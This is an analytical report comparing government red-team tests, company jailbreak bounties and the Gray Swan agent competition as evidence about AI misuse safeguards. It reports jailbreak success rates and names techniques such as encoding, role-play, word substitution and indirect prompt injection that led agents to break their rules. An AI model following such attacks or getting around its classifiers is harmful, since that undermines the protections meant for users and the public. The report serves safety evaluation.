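Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, in which the participant had to change the jailbreak substantially for some questions and feed in parts of the answer for the last one. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

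#### Later programmes

In May 2025 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the programme was invitation-only so that staff could respond to submissions quickly. It ended on 18 May, and participants moved on to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. The closing notice does not say how many took part or whether anyone won a reward.

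The four complete jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues reported may come from the May bounty, since the system that outsiders attacked to find them also protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the paper does not name that bounty.

The same paper reports that one participant found a complete jailbreak for a newer design, the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody found one for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, even though the maximum reward had risen to $35,000.

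By March 2026 Anthropic had a permanent programme, limited to questions about biological threats, with the same maximum. Participants get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the classifiers then in use. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids them to disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

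OpenAI announced its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent. Applicants had to describe their experience and submit a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited red teamers it had already vetted. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025).

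OpenAI (2025) kept the prizes for GPT-5, whose testing began on 16 September 2025, but added a requirement that the jailbreak must not trigger moderation. This fits OpenAI's argument that flags lead to bans, but it also makes the prize harder to win. A jailbreak that extracts every answer but gets flagged does not qualify, although a criminal with several accounts might still find it useful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, reduced the number of questions to five and covered the model only in the Codex Desktop app. Its results would therefore be weak evidence about GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT or through the API.

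In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 remained eligible until 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 was. The July notice omits how many people had taken part in earlier rounds, how long they had worked and whether anyone had won. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, so they can't supply these details. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed the old one, or because it wanted to attract more skilled people.

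### The Gray Swan agent competition

UK AISI sponsored a public testing competition on Gray Swan's online platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. It also coordinated the judging with the American institute. An automated system judged submissions first, and UK AISI's experts could review appeals.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, such as an assistant with access to medical records, and ran them on 22 models whose names they hid from participants. They awarded $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model.

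According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan and UK AISI, participants succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model repeatedly failed on every kind of behaviour tested.

Only part of this concerns misuse safeguards. Direct attacks, in which the user tried to make the agent break its rules, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, in which the attacker hid instructions in material that someone else's agent would read, succeeded in 27.1%. The direct attacks are closer to a misuse test, though the prohibited content included scams and copyrighted text, which are much less dangerous than weapons.

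The competition has had several successors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with both government institutes as partners. These rounds test only indirect attacks, so they provide evidence about protecting users from hijacked agents but not about stopping malicious users.

A public competition's success rate depends on what the organisers count. In a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people had 271,588 chats with 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of chats. Participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, so the success rate per submission was 12.8%.

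### Government tests and bounties compared

The table compares UK AISI's and US CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 to the companies' bounties, including Anthropic's February challenge, and to the 2025 Gray Swan competition.

| | Government red team | Company bounties | Gray Swan competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| System access | Prototypes, helpful-only models, and versions with some layers off | Usually one protected model, in a demo, through an API or in the ordinary product | 22 anonymous models with simulated tools |
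| Knowledge of the design | Internal policies and design details, plus known weaknesses at Anthropic | An outline of the architecture in Anthropic's first bounty | Scenarios and success criteria |
| Feedback per attempt | Live classifier scores at Anthropic, the monitor's written reasoning at OpenAI | The model's response, sometimes with grades or rubrics | The agent's response and a quick automated verdict |
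| Account bans | Off at OpenAI, not reported for Anthropic | Not reported, though some OpenAI prizes require that no moderation is triggered | Not reported |
| Duration | Months of repeated testing | One week to two months, later open-ended | About a month |
| Subject expertise | Attack specialists working with experts on the type of misuse | Mixed at Anthropic, vetted for relevant experience at OpenAI | Mixed |
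| Number and variety of testers | One or two specialist teams | 183 active participants in one bounty, 339 in the February challenge | Almost 2,000 |
| Pay | Salary, whatever they find | Up to $15,000 at first and $50,000 by 2026, with less for partial success | Shares of $171,800 |
| Publication | Selected findings, mostly from the company | Totals for some Anthropic programmes, no results in OpenAI's notices | A research paper with results by model |

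#### Access

Government testers get more access than a typical attacker has, so their results overstate how easily a real attack would succeed. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to encounter without the same access and expertise.

Inside information mainly helps a government red team find a jailbreak faster. Its results therefore underestimate how long an outsider would take to find a weakness, but they can be quite accurate about whether the weakness exists.

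Bounty participants get less inside information than government testers, so a bounty that finds nothing is more likely to overstate the strength of a company's safeguards. But bounties can be easier than real attacks. In the February challenge, participants learned from the grader when an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real product, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and updated its defences.

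Later bounties gave participants even more help. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and grading rubrics improved the quality of submissions.

However, a bounty's rules for success can make safeguards look stronger than they are. OpenAI's top prize requires one prompt that works on every question. Someone who needs three prompts to get all ten answers doesn't win it, but ends up with the same information. In the February challenge, Anthropic counted one clear universal jailbreak, but four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. The second number is more useful to a company that wants to know whether determined users can get the answers.

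#### Time

Participants in Anthropic's bounties spent thousands of hours in total, but the average per person was modest. The first bounty's 4,720 hours come to about 26 per active participant over two months, and the February challenge's 3,700 hours to about 11 per person. A few enthusiasts probably account for much of the total, so most participants probably spent less than these averages.

The people who found the four complete jailbreaks in the later bounty needed 27 hours on average. The later bounty tested a different system, but this average suggests that many participants in the first bounty may have stopped before they had a realistic chance of succeeding.

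The 27 hours also exclude the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. UK AISI's seven hours in 2025 also cover only one successful search, so the two figures are more comparable with each other than with a bounty's total hours. Based on these figures, the experts appear to have been about four times as fast, though the systems differed and UK AISI had better access. Comparing the seven hours with thousands of unsuccessful bounty hours would make the gap appear several hundredfold.

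Government teams also have the advantage of building up knowledge over several tests, which the hours spent on a single test don't reflect. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, so it could apply what it had learned from one product to the next. Bounty participants can do this too if they move from one programme to another, as Anthropic's did in May 2025.

Even the number of hours spent red-teaming in a public bounty is uncertain, because some people join for the free access to a model. Cunningham and colleagues excluded messages from accounts whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, since the account holders may have been using the model for something else.

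#### Expertise and pay

UK AISI has both attack specialists and biosecurity experts, which helps it get answers from a model and judge whether they are dangerous. Bounty organisers often leave that judgement to an automated grader, which participants can exploit. In Anthropic's first bounty, some of the highest-scoring reports relied on answers that earned points by being very long. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

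Pay affects which experts enter a bounty. Anthropic's first programme paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the February challenge paid about $15. Most of that money went to a few people, and many participants earned nothing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist normally earns $150 an hour. She thinks finding a universal jailbreak would take 100 hours and give her a one-in-three chance of winning a $25,000 prize. Her expected pay is about $83 an hour, so she would earn more from other work. A $50,000 prize would raise her expected pay to about $167 an hour, which would make the bounty worth entering.

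An unclaimed $50,000 prize is better evidence that a safeguard is strong than an unclaimed $15,000 prize, because it is more likely to have attracted people who could win it. No prize will attract everyone, though, because some researchers want to publish what they find, which a confidentiality agreement prevents, and a criminal with a working jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret.

### What bounties do better

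Hundreds of strangers bring a wider range of methods than a small team, whose members may share habits and favourite techniques. Successful participants in the February challenge used encoding, role-play, word substitution and prompt injection. Real attackers are just as varied, and some may try an idea that a professional would dismiss as silly.

Large competitions also produce enough data to compare models and find patterns that a red team working on one company's product could not. Researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario after 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses.

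Some bounties test the real product more faithfully than government tests do. Participants in OpenAI's bounties need existing ChatGPT accounts, and the first programme covered the version of ChatGPT agent available to the public. Government testers can also examine the finished product, but this adds to their work on prototypes and separate components.

Participants in a permanent bounty can keep testing a product after the government team has finished. If an engineer accidentally disconnects a filter in an update, a participant may notice the next day. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media, which helps it learn about attacks already in circulation.

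These strengths matter most for common attacks and ordinary attackers. For more complex weaknesses, Anthropic relies on expert teams.

### Why the hours cannot be pooled

Adding bounty hours to expert hours can hide how quickly an expert broke a system. Suppose, with invented figures, that bounty participants attack a system for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and a government expert then finds one in seven hours. The combined total would be one jailbreak in 3,007 hours.

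If the participants find jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability is 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/*T*. For 3,000 hours, that is about one jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

The expert's result suggests a rate of one per seven hours. That is about 140 times the bounty's upper bound.

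Pooling the results gives an average of one jailbreak per 3,007 hours, which is not accurate for either group. At that rate, an expert would have had only a 0.2% chance of finding one within seven hours. If the bounty participants had found one every seven hours, they would have found about 430.

Luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The expert's single seven-hour search gives a 90% confidence interval for their average search time that extends up to 136 hours. Even if the average were that long, the expert would find jailbreaks more than seven times as fast as the upper bound on the bounty's rate.

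A difference in skill could explain the gap only if it were extreme. The participants found nothing, which would have been very unlikely if those as productive as the expert had worked more than about 21 of the 3,000 hours between them. It is more plausible that they worked so few hours if much of the expert's speed came from access that no participant had.

#### The assumptions

The calculation assumes a constant success rate, but people learn as they work and also run out of ideas. In the February challenge, nobody had answered all eight questions by the end of the fifth day. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,640 by then, which put the 95% upper bound at one success per 880 hours. That bound implied at most about 1.2 successes in the last two days, but there were four.

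It also assumes that attempts are independent. A hundred people who all try the same famous jailbreak provide little more evidence than one person. If participants spent two-thirds of the 3,000 hours repeating other people's ideas, only 1,000 hours count, and the upper bound triples to one jailbreak per 333 hours.

Finally, a fair comparison requires everyone to attack the same system, with the same questions and definition of success. The published results don't meet this condition, because Anthropic's first bounty tested a prototype that refused far more than a normal product would, and UK AISI got its seven-hour result on a model it did not name. The real gap between experts and bounty participants could therefore be much larger or smaller than 140.

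### Whether an unclaimed prize means a safe system

Anthropic's two-stage classifier is the closest thing to a direct test of this inference. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries, and no participant found a jailbreak that got it to answer every test question in enough detail. But experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, so the bounty result didn't mean that none existed.

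The result of a public bounty can also mislead because it depends on when the bounty ends. If Anthropic had ended its February challenge after five days, it could have reported that hundreds of people had tried and none had got through all eight questions. Two days later, at least one person had, although the classifiers had not changed.

An unclaimed prize is more reassuring if the bounty was likely to find a weakness if one existed. In a hypothetical case, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a specialist could find a universal jailbreak in its system within a day. If the bounty had a 30% chance of finding such a jailbreak if one existed, an unclaimed prize should lower the company's estimate only to 41%. With a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to 9%.

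A company could measure that chance by including in the bounty an older version of its safeguards, with a jailbreak the company already knows about, and counting how many participants find that jailbreak. The published accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI bounties do not mention such a check.

An unclaimed prize is more informative about attackers who resemble the participants. If a company is mainly worried about people with moderate skill, a few weeks to spare and no inside knowledge, hundreds of failed attempts by similar people are directly relevant. Partial successes matter too. The best participant in Anthropic's first bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Someone who needed such an answer at each of ten steps, with a 60% chance each time, would get all ten 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). That calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores any help from incomplete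 answers, so it probably makes the safeguard look better than it is.

### Whether an expert bypass means an unsafe system

A universal jailbreak from a government team proves that the safeguard can fail, but not that the people the company is worried about could make it fail. In the example with a 50% chance of a serious weakness, if the experts succeed in every test, as UK AISI's had, another success leaves the estimate at 50%.

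How serious a jailbreak is depends on its details. One that takes ten minutes with a public method is a serious problem for almost any product that could help someone make a weapon. A jailbreak is a much smaller problem if it takes weeks, depends on live classifier scores and produces poor answers, although it becomes more serious if someone leaks it.

To find out how an expert result applies to outsiders, the same experts could repeat the test with ordinary accounts, bans switched on and no inside information. They would need comparable systems that they had not already broken. If they took 70 hours instead of seven (both figures are invented), access would account for a factor of 10 in the earlier example's 140-fold gap, and skill and other differences would account for the remaining factor of 14. The published results do not separate the effects of access and skill, because the testers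 with the best access were also among the most skilled.
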